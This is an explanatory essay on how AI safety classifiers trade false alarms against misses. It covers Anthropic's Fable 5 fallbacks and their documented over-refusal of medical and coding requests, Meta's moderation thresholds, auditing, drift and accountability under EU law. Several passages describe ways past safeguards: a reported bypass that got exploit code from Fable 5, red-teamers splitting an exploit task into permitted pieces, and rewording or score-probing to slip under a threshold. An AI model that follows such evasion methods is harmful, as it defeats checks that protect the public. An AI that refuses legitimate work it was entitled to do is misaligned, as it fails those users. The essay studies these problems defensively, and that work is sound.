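| No change | 1,095 | 1,000 | 5 | 5,500 |
| Higher threshold | 185 | 100 | 15 | 2,000 |
| Better detector | 153 | 58 | 5 | 790 |
| Reroute instead of blocking | 1,095 | 1,000 | 5 | 2,450 |

The higher threshold cuts flags by 83% and the better detector cuts them by 86%. Users would hardly notice the difference, but the higher threshold lets three times as many harmful requests through.

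A company can raise a threshold in minutes and lower it again if something goes wrong, but no threshold can separate a toxicology student from a poisoner if their messages get the same score. Retraining the detector can separate them if their messages differ in a way it missed before. Retraining takes longer, though, and the new detector may misjudge requests that the old one handled well.

Changing the action affects how much harm each classification error does, but not which errors occur. This can help even when a student and a poisoner type the same words. Anthropic made this kind of change when it replaced Fable 5's silent limits on AI research with a visible fallback.

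### Fable 5's safety margin

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it blocked almost all biology queries. Anthropic later explained that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months. Flagged requests about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity went to the older Claude Opus 4.8.

At launch, Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. As The Hacker News (2026) pointed out, this figure includes correct blocks, so it isn't a false positive rate. It is also an average across all users, so a biologist could have encountered the fallback in nearly every session.

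For cybersecurity, Anthropic has published a list of what the classifiers should and shouldn't block, in four categories:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, spyware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models can't find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known good actors |
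| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow, apart from some false positives |

The safety margin is the traffic in the bottom two categories that the classifiers block anyway. Anthropic hasn't published the thresholds or how much traffic falls inside the margin.

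The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. Suppose a pipeline blocks everything that scores above 0.05, and requests for ransomware score above 0.5. A rewording that lowers scores by a third would let through a request that originally scored 0.06, but the answer would be of little use to a criminal. To get ransomware, the criminal would need a rewording that lowers the score at least tenfold.

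Better training can shrink the margin, but it can't determine which requests in the high-risk category should be allowed. A penetration tester, whom a company pays to break into its systems, may send the same request as a criminal, but the tester has permission. Anthropic therefore offers vetted users versions of its models with fewer safeguards, so the action depends on who is asking.

### The June bypass

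Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

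Anthropic found in tests that weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit. In Anthropic's view, the bypass had reached only into the safety margin.

The company still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. That figure doesn't show how well the classifier would stop a different technique. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but didn't say how many more. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

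If Anthropic was right about the bypass, the trade looks poor under the cost rule, because many programmers put up with extra false alarms to prevent answers that were already available from older models. But by then a miss could do far more harm than the answer itself, because another embarrassing report might have kept the model offline for all its users.

### The August update

On 7 August, Anthropic replaced the biology classifier with the version described earlier, which was retrained on rewritten rules. Experts inside and outside the company had commented on the changes. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, but that model was now Opus 5, so people whose questions triggered the classifier got better answers than they would have in June.

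Biology-related fallbacks fell by 85% as a result, close to the reduction that the higher threshold and the better detector each achieve in the example above. Anthropic said it had verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content. It didn't publish the share of harmful requests that the old and new classifiers each missed, so outsiders can't tell whether the new one misses more.

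The description of the work suggests that the detector improved, but some of the 85% must come from the new rules. In June, Anthropic meant to block most biology, so a fallback on a classroom question followed the policy, but in August the same fallback counted as a mistake.

Independent researchers had measured the problem in July. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) gave published medical questions to Fable 5, two older Claude models and GPT-5. Fable 5 refused 17.4% of the questions in MedQA, which imitates the US medical licensing exam, 20.0% of those in PubMedQA, which asks about research papers, and 99.4% of the 1,122 cases in RareBench, which tests the diagnosis of rare diseases. None of the other models refused more than 0.4% of any set.

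The refusals depended on the subject much more than on the difficulty. By the paper's figures, Fable 5 refused about 30% of MedQA's basic-science questions but only about 3% of the others. Okonkwo and colleagues also reworded the prompt for the 1,115 rare-disease cases that Fable 5 had refused, and it refused 1,011 of them again. It still refused nearly all the cases from a collection dominated by severe metabolic disorders in children, but only about half of those from another collection. (The paper assigns these last two rates to the original wording, but they add up only for the reworded prompts.)

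If most of these cases had been just above the threshold, rewording would probably have brought more of them below it. That suggests Anthropic needed to retrain the classifier, and that a slightly higher threshold would have achieved little. Repeating the tests now would show how far false alarms have fallen, but not whether misses have risen, because none of the questions were harmful.

Coding tasks also triggered the safeguards often. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) found at least one fallback in 27.6% of 801 trials with Fable 5, compared with 20.9% in Anthropic's figures. Two thirds of the trials ran with restricted permissions, such as no administrator rights. A classifier may mistake an agent's attempt to work around a restriction for an intrusion, which could explain some of the difference. Both rates are several times Anthropic's reported average of under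 5% for all sessions.

Anthropic changed the cybersecurity rules when it released Fable 5.1 on 1 September. The model may now look for vulnerabilities in source code, which defenders usually have, but not in compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to work from. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), Anthropic widened the safety margin because Fable 5.1 is more capable, yet expected significantly fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. False positives can fall despite the wider margin because it now surrounds a smaller set of forbidden tasks and the updated classifier is better at recognising defensive work. Some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

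This time Anthropic also published evidence about misses. The new classifiers caught every request in its test set of harmful cybersecurity requests. Fable 5.1 was also about as hard to break as Fable 5 for an automated attacker that could make 400 calls to the model and backtrack whenever the safeguards blocked it. This is better evidence than the company gave for biology, but a test on which the classifier catches everything can't show how it would do on harder examples.

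### Meta's higher thresholds

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced in January 2025 that it would remove fewer posts by mistake. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said the filters would need "much higher confidence" before taking anything down. He called this a tradeoff and predicted that "we're going to catch less bad stuff".

Meta mainly changed its thresholds, but it also stopped using its filters to look for minor violations and instead waited for users to report them. It switched off some systems that made too many mistakes, gave other classifiers more signals, and required several layers of review before some removals.

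Meta's later reports allow a rough check on Zuckerberg's prediction. The table's last column gives the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook, which Meta estimates by labelling samples of content.

| Period | Mistaken removals | Violent and graphic content |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | Perhaps 10–20% of removals | 0.06–0.07% |
| January–March 2025 | US mistakes down by half | About 0.09% |
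| April–June 2025 | US mistakes down by more than 75% | Higher; no figure in Meta's summary |
| July–September 2025 | Under 10% of removals on Facebook and under 13% on Instagram | 0.19–0.20% |
| October–December 2025 | Steady, apart from a brief bug that more than doubled false positives | 0.15–0.16% |
| April–June 2026 | About 9% on Facebook and 8% on Instagram | 0.20–0.21% |

Zuckerberg was right about violent content, at least at first. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) attributed the first rise in this content partly to the company's work to reduce mistakes and partly to people sharing more of it. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) attributed the next rise to the changes alone, and the company took steps to counter it.

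Prevalence is now about three times what it was in late 2024, but the thresholds don't account for all of the increase. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), the rise in summer 2025 was largely due to new training and procedures for the reviewers who label the samples. In *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), Meta attributed the decline that followed to adjustments to its detection technology. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* attributed the latest rise to real-world events. Meta reported little change for most other kinds of harmful content.

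The fall in US mistakes overstates any improvement in Meta's judgement, because a company that removes fewer posts will make fewer mistakes even if its judgement is no better. Suppose Meta used to remove a million posts, 15% of them wrongly, and now gets 10% wrong. To cut mistakes by 75%, from 150,000 to 37,500, it would have to remove only 375,000 posts, and correct removals would fall from 850,000 to 337,500. These totals are invented and the error rates mix US and worldwide figures, but Meta did report acting on less content across a range of policy areas in early 2025.

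Even so, Meta has published estimates of both kinds of mistake, which Anthropic didn't do for its biology update. Companies that follow Meta's example need to keep their labelling consistent. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) described an earlier rise in measured violent content that came from training labellers to be more accurate. A company that changes its labelling can relabel some old samples under the new instructions so that it can compare estimates from before and after the change.

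### Trying a change before users feel it

A team can test a new detector or threshold in shadow mode, as Anthropic did to measure its 0.05% refusal rate, while the old version still makes the decisions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the method for software that manages computer networks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* suggests scoring each case by the difference

predicted cost of the new version's action − predicted cost of the old version's action

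and continuing the trial until the result is stable under a range of conditions. For a content filter, the difference is zero whenever the two versions choose the same action. Reviewers who want to know which version is better therefore only need to label the requests on which they disagree.

*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a shadow trial of a monitor built to catch AI agents making up content. One of the monitor's rules looked for repeated boilerplate. On its first run with live data, the rule flagged a star-rating field that about ten sources legitimately shared, and it would have raised the same false alarm every day. The researchers changed the rule that day to look for repeated descriptive sentences, and the monitor then raised no alarms for 26 days.

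Going 26 days without a false alarm is only limited evidence that false alarms are rare, because a monitor that raised one on one day in nine would still have about a 5% chance of such a run. The trial also couldn't show whether the monitor would catch a real fabrication, since it flagged nothing. The researchers relied on a separate test for that, with only six bad examples and four good ones.

A log-only trial suits a company that has no filter yet. Every request gets an answer, so reviewers can see where flagged conversations lead. Harmful requests get answers too, which may be acceptable for requests about padlocks but not for those about nerve agents. Neither kind of trial affects users, so neither can show how people will react once the system starts blocking them.

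Appeals can reveal false alarms, but only those that users notice and care enough to report. A student who gets a refusal may just ask another chatbot. Appeals may also fall after a change simply because the company blocked fewer people. Misses rarely lead to complaints, so companies pay or invite outsiders to look for them. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne, a site where security researchers report flaws, for people who had found ways past its cybersecurity safeguards.

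### Selective labels

Judges who set bail have a similar difficulty learning from their mistakes. They can find out whether a defendant would come back to court only if they release that person. *The Selective Labels Problem* uses this example to show why it is hard to test whether an algorithm would decide better than the judges. The cases with known outcomes aren't a random sample, because the judges selected them.

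A chatbot company knows even less than a court about the results of its decisions. It never learns what harm a blocked request would have done, and it rarely learns what harm an allowed request did, because a crime such as burglary happens away from the chatbot. In most cases the best available label is a reviewer's opinion of the text, and reviewers mainly read what the detector has flagged.

Retraining the detector on reviewers' opinions can leave it missing the same harmful content as before. If a new slang term for a drug gets a low score, nobody reviews the messages that contain it, so the next version of the detector doesn't learn the term either. The problem is worse if the company skips the reviewers and treats every blocked request as harmful. The padlock question that scored 0.42 would then become a training example of harm, and its score would rise.

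Statisticians often correct an unrepresentative sample by giving more weight to the kinds of case it contains too few of. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) explains why such corrections often fail here, even when the data include everything the decision-makers knew. If judges never release a certain kind of defendant, there are no outcomes to give more weight to. The researchers propose that where experts nearly always make the same decision, the algorithm can learn from that decision instead. A moderation team could do this for requests that every reviewer would block, though the detector would then also learn any prejudice the reviewers share.

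A company can get some of the missing labels by sending a random sample of allowed requests to reviewers. *PinSieve* (2026) describes such audits in a working system that checks the quality of images and text. If an item had a probability *q* of being audited, it counts as 1/*q* items. The estimated miss rate is

(total weight of harmful items that the system allowed) / (total weight of all harmful items found)

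Suppose reviewers read everything a pipeline flagged and find 95 harmful requests, each with a weight of 1. They also read half of the 2,000 requests just below the threshold and 1 in 1,000 of the roughly 997,000 others that the pipeline allowed. If they find two harmful requests near the threshold and none in the other sample, each of the two has a weight of 2, and the estimated miss rate is 4/(95 + 4), or about 4%.

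One more harmful request among the others would count as 1,000 and raise the estimate to 91%. If there were only one, the audit would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it. The estimate would be a little too low in almost every audit and far too high in the rare audit that found the request. *PinSieve* limits extreme weights to prevent such jumps. With a limit of 100, the estimate would rise only to 52%, but limiting the weights also makes the company more likely to underestimate its misses.

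Audits therefore work well for Meta, where about 1 in 500 views of Facebook content involves violent material, but poorly for harms that occur at a rate of 1 in 10,000 or less. A company with rare harms has to focus most of its audits where it expects harm and use red-teamers to look for it elsewhere.

A company could audit blocked requests by letting a few through at random and seeing how the conversations continue. It could do this for lock-picking, where one more answer does little damage, but for weapons it has to rely on experts' judgment of the request itself.

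### When people and attacks change

A detector that passed every test before launch can get worse even if no one changes it, because the requests it scores change. This is called drift, and the pipeline's own actions cause some of it.

Harmless users may leave because of interventions. Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests to different AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. When such users leave, the classifier can seem to improve. Suppose 1% of users are biologists who trigger the classifier in half their sessions, and everyone else triggers it in 0.1% of theirs. If half the biologists leave, the overall rate of interventions falls by about 40%, although the classifier hasn't changed. The rate can also rise after a real improvement, if biologists come back with harder questions. A company can separate changes in the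 classifier from changes in how people use it by running the old and new classifiers on the same stored requests.

Attackers adapt too. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired to test Fable 5.1, spent about 74 hours trying to get working exploits for publicly known vulnerabilities. The classifiers blocked requests that stated the goal, so in ten sessions the testers split the task into pieces that Anthropic's policy allows, such as fixing a bug or explaining a type of flaw. Four of these sessions led to a working exploit, and in each one a weaker model supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have produced similar results on their own.

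Lowering the threshold would have been a poor remedy because it would also have blocked many programmers asking for the same pieces. Stopping such an attack requires a detector that analyzes multiple conversations together, or an action against the account. This is one reason Anthropic keeps all traffic to Fable 5 and similarly capable models for 30 days. It also uses the stored requests to find false positives, but storing them means business customers lose some privacy.

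Monitoring software can warn a company when its traffic changes. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) tested a monitor on Llama Guard 3, an openly available detector. The test started with clean traffic and gradually added a new type of harm until it made up 30% of the items. The monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs, typically when the new harm had reached 11.5% of traffic. By then, about 420 harmful items would have arrived. The monitor also raised false alarms in 14 of 90 runs with clean traffic. Such a monitor could help a service facing a flood of new attacks, but it would probably miss a harm that never exceeds 1 request in 10,000.

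Another approach compares the detector with a second model, the "canary", and raises an alarm if they keep disagreeing. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) recommends choosing a canary that attackers haven't practised against and basing the alarm threshold on how often the two models disagree on harmless traffic. This method misses attacks that fool both models, because the models then agree.

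What counts as harmful can also change while the requests stay the same. Anthropic wants to stop Fable from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find, so the boundary moves whenever a competitor releases a better model. Its draft scale for rating jailbreaks gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software, which became public in December 2021. In the example, no other tool could find the flaw at the time, so a jailbreak that made a model find it would have been severe. Today the same jailbreak would score zero, because every scanner detects the flaw. A classifier trained on the old labels would still block the request, so its developers would have to retrain it.

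## Who is accountable for a decision made in layers

A company that finds a mistake in its filter can't always fix it, because the detector may belong to someone else. One app can combine a detector from one firm with a language model from another, and a third firm's staff may handle the appeals. If this pipeline blocks a harmless user, it can be hard to say who made the decision.

### One blocked request and five parties

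Suppose a customer who is locked out of their own shed asks a home-repair app's chat assistant how to open a padlock without the key. The detector scores the message 0.42, above the threshold of 0.40, so the app says it can't help. The customer appeals, and a reviewer upholds the block.

| Party | What it chose | What it could truthfully say |
|---|---|---|
| Detector vendor | The labels: its raters marked lock-picking questions as advice on illegal acts | "We supply a score. Our customers decide what to block." |
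| Model provider | The default: its service blocks at 0.40 unless the customer changes the setting | "Customers can pick any threshold or turn blocking off." |
| App company's engineers | The action: they left blocking on and set up no fallback | "We never picked a threshold." |
| App company's policy team | The rule: the app must not help anyone break in | "Our rule lets people open their own locks." |
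| Reviewer at an outside firm | The appeal result, after seeing only the message and its score | "The guide asks whether the message fits the category, and it does." |

The provider set the threshold at 0.40 for thousands of products it knew nothing about, and the engineers accepted it without thinking. So nobody considered how many locked-out customers a home-repair app should turn away to stop one burglar.

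The block can be a mistake even if every part works as documented. Suppose the score is calibrated on the vendor's test data, half of which is harmful, but only 1 in 100 people who ask this app about locks is a burglar. The correction for rare harm then gives

odds of harm = (0.42 / 0.58) × (1 / 99) ≈ 0.007

or a probability of about 0.7%. If a miss is as bad as 20 false alarms, the app should block only above 4.8%. But the vendor doesn't know who uses the app, and the app company doesn't know what was in the vendor's test data, so neither can do this calculation alone.

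*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) calls the result "accountability fragmentation" and gives several reasons for it. Companies in a supply chain may keep what they know about risks secret for commercial reasons, or may not realise they have created a risk. Some risks come from how the companies' technologies interact, so they appear only when someone uses the finished product.

### The problem of many hands

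Political theorists studied this difficulty in governments long before AI companies faced it. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called it the problem of many hands, because so many officials contribute to a policy that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. People usually respond by blaming whoever is in charge or the whole organisation. Thompson thought both responses distort responsibility, and preferred to ask whether each official helped cause the outcome and did so willingly.

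All five parties in the padlock case helped cause the outcome, since a different choice by any of them could have got the customer an answer. Their excuses are mostly about what they didn't know. The vendor didn't know how the app would use the score, and the reviewer didn't know about the lost key.

Thompson (2014) argues in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* that ignorance doesn't always excuse a manager. Managers don't have to foresee the exact mistake a subordinate will make, but some kinds of fault are so common that any competent manager should expect them. By that standard, a home-repair company that turns on a filter against break-in advice should expect customers to ask about locks.

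Thompson also recommends describing the failure narrowly. It may be impossible to find one person who caused an oil spill, but it may be easier to find the people who skipped the usual precautions when drilling the well. In the padlock case, the narrow failure is that the engineers launched the filter without trying it on ordinary questions about locks.

The 9/11 Commission chose not to blame individuals. Thompson objects that its report relied on phrases such as "information was not shared", from which reformers couldn't tell whose job to change. A log entry that reads "request blocked" similarly doesn't identify who was responsible for the decision.

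Machine learning increases the number of people involved in a decision. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) describe in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* how different groups may define the task, collect the data, choose the model, train it and monitor it after launch. Many of these groups start from a general-purpose model that another company trained, and that model also had many makers.

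It also introduces a new excuse, that some errors are inevitable. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin-cancer detector with an expected accuracy of 94%. Its developers can respond to any wrong diagnosis by saying they expected some errors. A company with a false-alarm budget of 0.1% could likewise say that the padlock customer's false alarm was within the budget. That may be a fair answer about one customer, but whoever chose the 0.1% should be able to defend it, including to a group of customers who get far more than their share of the errors.

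The firms behind an app are linked only by contracts, without the chain of command that a government department has. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, argue that there is typically "no one actor in overall control". Each firm may know little about firms even one or two steps away, a limit the researchers call the accountability horizon. The chain can also change from one request to the next. In a cascade, for example, one message may stop at the first company's detector while another goes on to a second company's model.

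A small app developer may also lack the bargaining power to get a vendor's test data, because it usually needs a big provider much more than the provider needs any one developer. Outsiders often can't see who is involved. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) notes that there is still relatively little documentation of which organisations supply which.

Cooper and colleagues are more optimistic about tracing a harm to its source, which they consider an "addressable technical challenge". That seems right for the padlock case, where all the facts exist but are spread across five parties.

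### Whether named owners solve the problem

Layers can make responsibility clearer. When a single model refuses a request because of its training, it may be impossible to tell whether it misjudged the request or learned too strict a standard. A layered pipeline can log the score and the threshold separately, so the app company knows whether to ask the vendor about the score or the provider about the threshold. Naming an owner for each part also makes someone specific responsible for its errors.

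This works well when one part is faulty. If the vendor's raters had mislabelled questions about gardening as advice on illegal acts, the owner of the labels would be accountable. But it works badly when the fault is in how the parts work together. In the padlock case, the owner of the detector could show that its scores were calibrated on the test data, and the owner of the default could show that customers were free to change it. The five classifiers discussed earlier have the same problem, because each team can meet its own target while nobody is responsible for the combined false positive rate.

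Thompson's remedy is to appoint overseers to monitor the organisation's structure and change it when necessary. If they neglect this, people know whom to blame, even for a failure with many causes. Thompson admits that this ironically means "creating more hands", though with more precisely defined responsibilities. For the home-repair app, the overseer would be one person who answers for the share of harmless customers that the whole pipeline turns away.

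That person needs the power to change any setting or replace a supplier. Otherwise the company has only decided in advance whom to blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. The padlock reviewer is an obvious candidate because they handle the case last and have the least information. This could also happen inside a single company. British Columbia's lawsuit over Tumbler Ridge alleges that OpenAI's reviewers wanted to tell the police. If that is true, naming them as the owners of the decision would blame the people who wanted a different outcome.

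*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes dividing responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent the harm. By that test, the app company's engineers bear most of the responsibility for the padlock block. They knew what their customers did, could change the threshold, and could have found the problem in an afternoon of testing. The provider should be responsible for its default, especially if it knows that few customers change it. The vendor should be responsible for its labels and for telling customers what was in its test data.

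The customer shouldn't have to work any of this out. The app company should answer to the customer first and then take the matter up with its suppliers, because it is the only party with a relationship to both.

### Who controls the settings

Cloud companies divide control over filters in different ways. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails, a filtering service for AI apps, has a detect mode much like Microsoft's "annotate only" mode. In both modes, the customer's code determines what happens after content is flagged.

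| Service | What the supplier fixes | What the customer can choose | If the customer chooses nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | Categories, scores and flags | Every threshold and action | Nothing happens to flagged content |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | Classifiers and confidence levels | Whether to use them, how strict they are, and whether they block or only report | No guardrail runs |
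| Microsoft's content filters | Classifiers and severity levels | Thresholds, and "annotate only" with Microsoft's approval | The service blocks medium and high severity |
| Claude through Anthropic's API | Classifiers, thresholds and which requests may fall back | Whether to use a fallback, and which model | The request gets a refusal |

Default settings matter most for accountability because busy developers often leave them alone. If 95 of a provider's 100 customers keep its default threshold, the provider has in practice chosen the threshold for 95 products. The provider can say that each customer was free to change it, and each customer can say that it relied on the provider's expertise.

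Microsoft and Amazon give their levels similar names, but Microsoft's levels measure how severe the content is, while Amazon's measure how confident the classifier is that the content is harmful. Amazon's medium setting blocks content that the classifier flags with medium or high confidence. A developer who moved an app from one service to the other and selected "medium" on both would unintentionally change the policy.

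Microsoft requires customers to get its approval before they turn off blocking. A customer that has applied can hardly claim it didn't know about the setting, and Microsoft can't claim it didn't know the customer wanted to use it.

Anthropic's fallback rules split a single action between two companies, because API customers have to set up the fallback themselves. Until they do, a refusal arrives with a reason for stopping and the status code 200, which web software uses for successful requests. A developer who checks only for error codes could miss the refusal and confuse the user by showing an empty answer, even though it was Anthropic's classifier that stopped the request.

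Access to milder safeguards also depends on the company behind the app. Anthropic says that it considers "a range of account trust signals", and organisations that do legitimate security or life-sciences work can apply for verification. An app's customers normally reach Claude through the app company's account, so Anthropic may never see the credentials of a well-qualified security engineer who uses the app.

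### When a score is itself a decision

The vendor's best defence is that it only supplies a score. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, used this defence in a case that reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU).

A lender had refused a loan to a woman, known in the case as OQ, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked the agency for the data it held on her and for the erasure of some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its clients made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, and she went to court.

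The case turned on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The article gives people the right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU considered whether SCHUFA's score met the three conditions:

1. **There must be a decision.** The court held that this term is broad enough to include a calculated probability that someone will repay a loan.
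2. **The decision must rest solely on automated processing.** SCHUFA's software calculated the score automatically.
3. **The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person.** According to the German court, banks refused the loan in almost all cases when the score was too low.

The court concluded that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. Otherwise, the woman could have been left without an explanation from either company. SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain the lender's decision, and the lender couldn't have explained how SCHUFA calculated the score. The padlock customer has much the same problem with the vendor and the app company.

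Article 22 prohibits these decisions unless they are necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises them, or the person has explicitly consented. If the basis is a contract or consent, the person must at least be able to give their own view, contest the decision and get a human to intervene. A score supplier that comes under the article therefore has legal duties of its own, whatever its supply contract says about who decides.

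The ruling makes a vendor's legal position depend on what its customers do. Suppose one customer automatically suspends 99% of the accounts a detector flags, while another only logs the flags and has staff investigate each account. The vendor's defence is much weaker in the first case, even though the detector and its scores are identical. To assess its position, a vendor has to ask its customers how often they depart from the score. Adding a reviewer may not help much if the reviewer nearly always agrees with the score.

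The ruling concerned credit, so courts would have to decide how it applies to safety detectors. A refused answer about a padlock is probably too minor to count as a significant effect, and the detector rates the message more than the person. A score that predicts whether a user is dangerous, and leads a company to close the account, is much closer to SCHUFA's. The ruling also doesn't excuse the customer, which may be making an automated decision of its own.

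The law may change, because the European Commission has proposed amending the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify digital rules. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, warned that the proposal would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that a draft from the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop this change. The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026 (Council, *Digital rulebook*, 2026) and must now negotiate with the European Parliament.

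### What a person can ask about a score

In a second credit case, the CJEU considered how much a company must explain about an automated assessment. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Dun & Bradstreet's explanation to her implied that her credit was very good, which was inconsistent with the refusal.

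The court ruled that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how, according to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). Handing over an algorithm isn't enough, because few people could understand it. Telling the customer how much different data would have changed the result may help.

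Dun & Bradstreet argued that its method was a trade secret. The court held that a company that claims this must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. A national law can't automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is involved.

Together, the rulings make it harder for a vendor to avoid accountability by saying that its customers make the decisions or that its method is secret. A vendor whose scores largely determine what happens to people can owe them an explanation. It may be able to keep some details of its method from them, but not from a regulator.

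To explain the decision well, the app company would tell the padlock customer that the detector classified the question as lock-picking advice, that the app blocks such questions automatically, and, if true, that mentioning the lost key would have lowered the score. The company would need the vendor's help with the last point, because it can't work that out without testing the detector.

### Detection and decision in the Digital Services Act

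The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, normally requires a service that hosts users' content to send the user a statement of reasons when it removes a post or suspends an account for breaking its rules. The statement must say whether software found the content and, separately, what part software played in the decision.

Online platforms, except those run by small companies, also send these statements to the European Commission's public Transparency Database, with personal data removed. One field records whether detection was automated, and another records whether the decision was fully, partially or not automated. If a classifier finds an account and staff decide to ban it, as happened with the first Tumbler Ridge account, the entries would be "yes" and "not automated". If a user reports a post and software removes it without human review, the entries would be "no"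 and "fully automated".

Under the DSA, users have at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge. The platform can't decide these complaints solely by automated means, and qualified staff must supervise the process. A reviewer who saw only the message and its score might satisfy that rule, but the DSA also requires platforms to handle complaints diligently. It would be hard to call a review diligent if the reviewer couldn't see the facts at issue in the appeal. Users who lose can take the dispute to an independent body outside the courts.

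Amaury Trujillo, Tiziano Fagni and Stefano Cresci studied the database's first 100 days, starting in September 2023, and found that eight large social media platforms had submitted 353 million statements. That is about 3.5 million a day, far too many for outsiders to check one by one. The researchers also found many inconsistencies in the data, most of all in the statements from X, formerly Twitter. The platforms fill in the fields themselves, so a platform that labels its decisions carelessly can look more or less automated than it is.

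Even accurate entries would leave out much of what an outsider needs, because the database has no fields for the score, the threshold, the detector's version or its supplier. If a platform's removals fell by 80%, researchers couldn't tell from the database whether the platform had raised a threshold or installed a better detector. The label "partially automated" can also cover both a reviewer who reads everything carefully and one who approves a software recommendation every few seconds.

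The EU's Digital Services Act also requires platforms to publish indicators of their automated tools' accuracy and possible error rates. But the law was written for stored and published content, so it doesn't clearly apply when a chatbot refuses to answer a private question.

### A record that an outsider could check

A better record would let someone outside the company reconstruct a single case. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) discusses an approach called reviewability, which Jennifer Cobbe and others proposed. Companies would record "contextually appropriate information" at every stage, including the human choices made before anyone trained a model. For a safety pipeline, a record might look like this:

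| Field | Entry in the padlock case | What it lets an outsider do |
|---|---|---|
| Case number and path | One detector ran; no second check | See which companies were involved |
| Detector version | Illegal-advice detector, version 3.1 | Run the same version again |
| Score | 0.42 | Compare it with the new result |
| Threshold | 0.40, the provider's default; no reason given | Ask who set it and why |
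| Rule | Block at or above the threshold; policy team turned the category on | Check that the action followed the rule |
| Action | Blocked with a notice; no fallback set up | See what the customer experienced |
| Owners | One name each for the detector, threshold, rule and action, and one for the whole pipeline | Know whom to question |
| Appeal result | Upheld; reviewer saw only the message and score | Judge whether the appeal was worth anything |

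"No reason given" may be the most useful entry in the table. If the app company had required a reason for every threshold before launch, someone would have had to compare the harm of helping a burglar with the harm of turning away a customer. The version number helps only if the vendor keeps old versions of its detector, because an upgrade can change the score.

No single company in the padlock case could fill in the whole record. The vendor knows which version ran, the provider knows the threshold, and the outside firm knows what its reviewer saw. They would need to attach the same case number to each request and agree in their contracts to share their entries when someone appeals.

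A record of a decision is much more useful with the message attached, but it then becomes a file of private conversations, some about illness, sex or crime. The GDPR's basic principles require companies to keep personal data no longer than necessary, but also to be able to show that they followed the rules.

One compromise is to keep the text of blocked requests until the deadline for an appeal has passed, then delete it and keep the rest of the record. A company that deleted the text after 30 days couldn't rerun the detector for a customer who appealed in the third month. It could keep a cryptographic fingerprint of the message to confirm that a customer's copy matched the original, but this works only if the customer still has a copy.

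Misses are harder to reconstruct. If a company stored the text of flagged requests only, its records would leave out nearly all conversations, including the harmful ones that got through. If a burglar used one of the answers, the owner of the shed could learn nothing from those records. Keeping the score and version number for every request, without the text, would at least show whether a known conversation had scored just below the threshold or far below it.

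Publishing a threshold is less risky than publishing scores. Attackers who know that a filter blocks at 0.40 but can't see their messages' scores still have to guess at wordings and see which ones get through. If they can see the scores, they can learn from every failure. When a change lowers a message's score from 0.90 to 0.84, the message is still blocked, but the attackers know to keep going in the same direction. Publishing the threshold is riskier if the detector is openly available, because anyone can then calculate the scores themselves.

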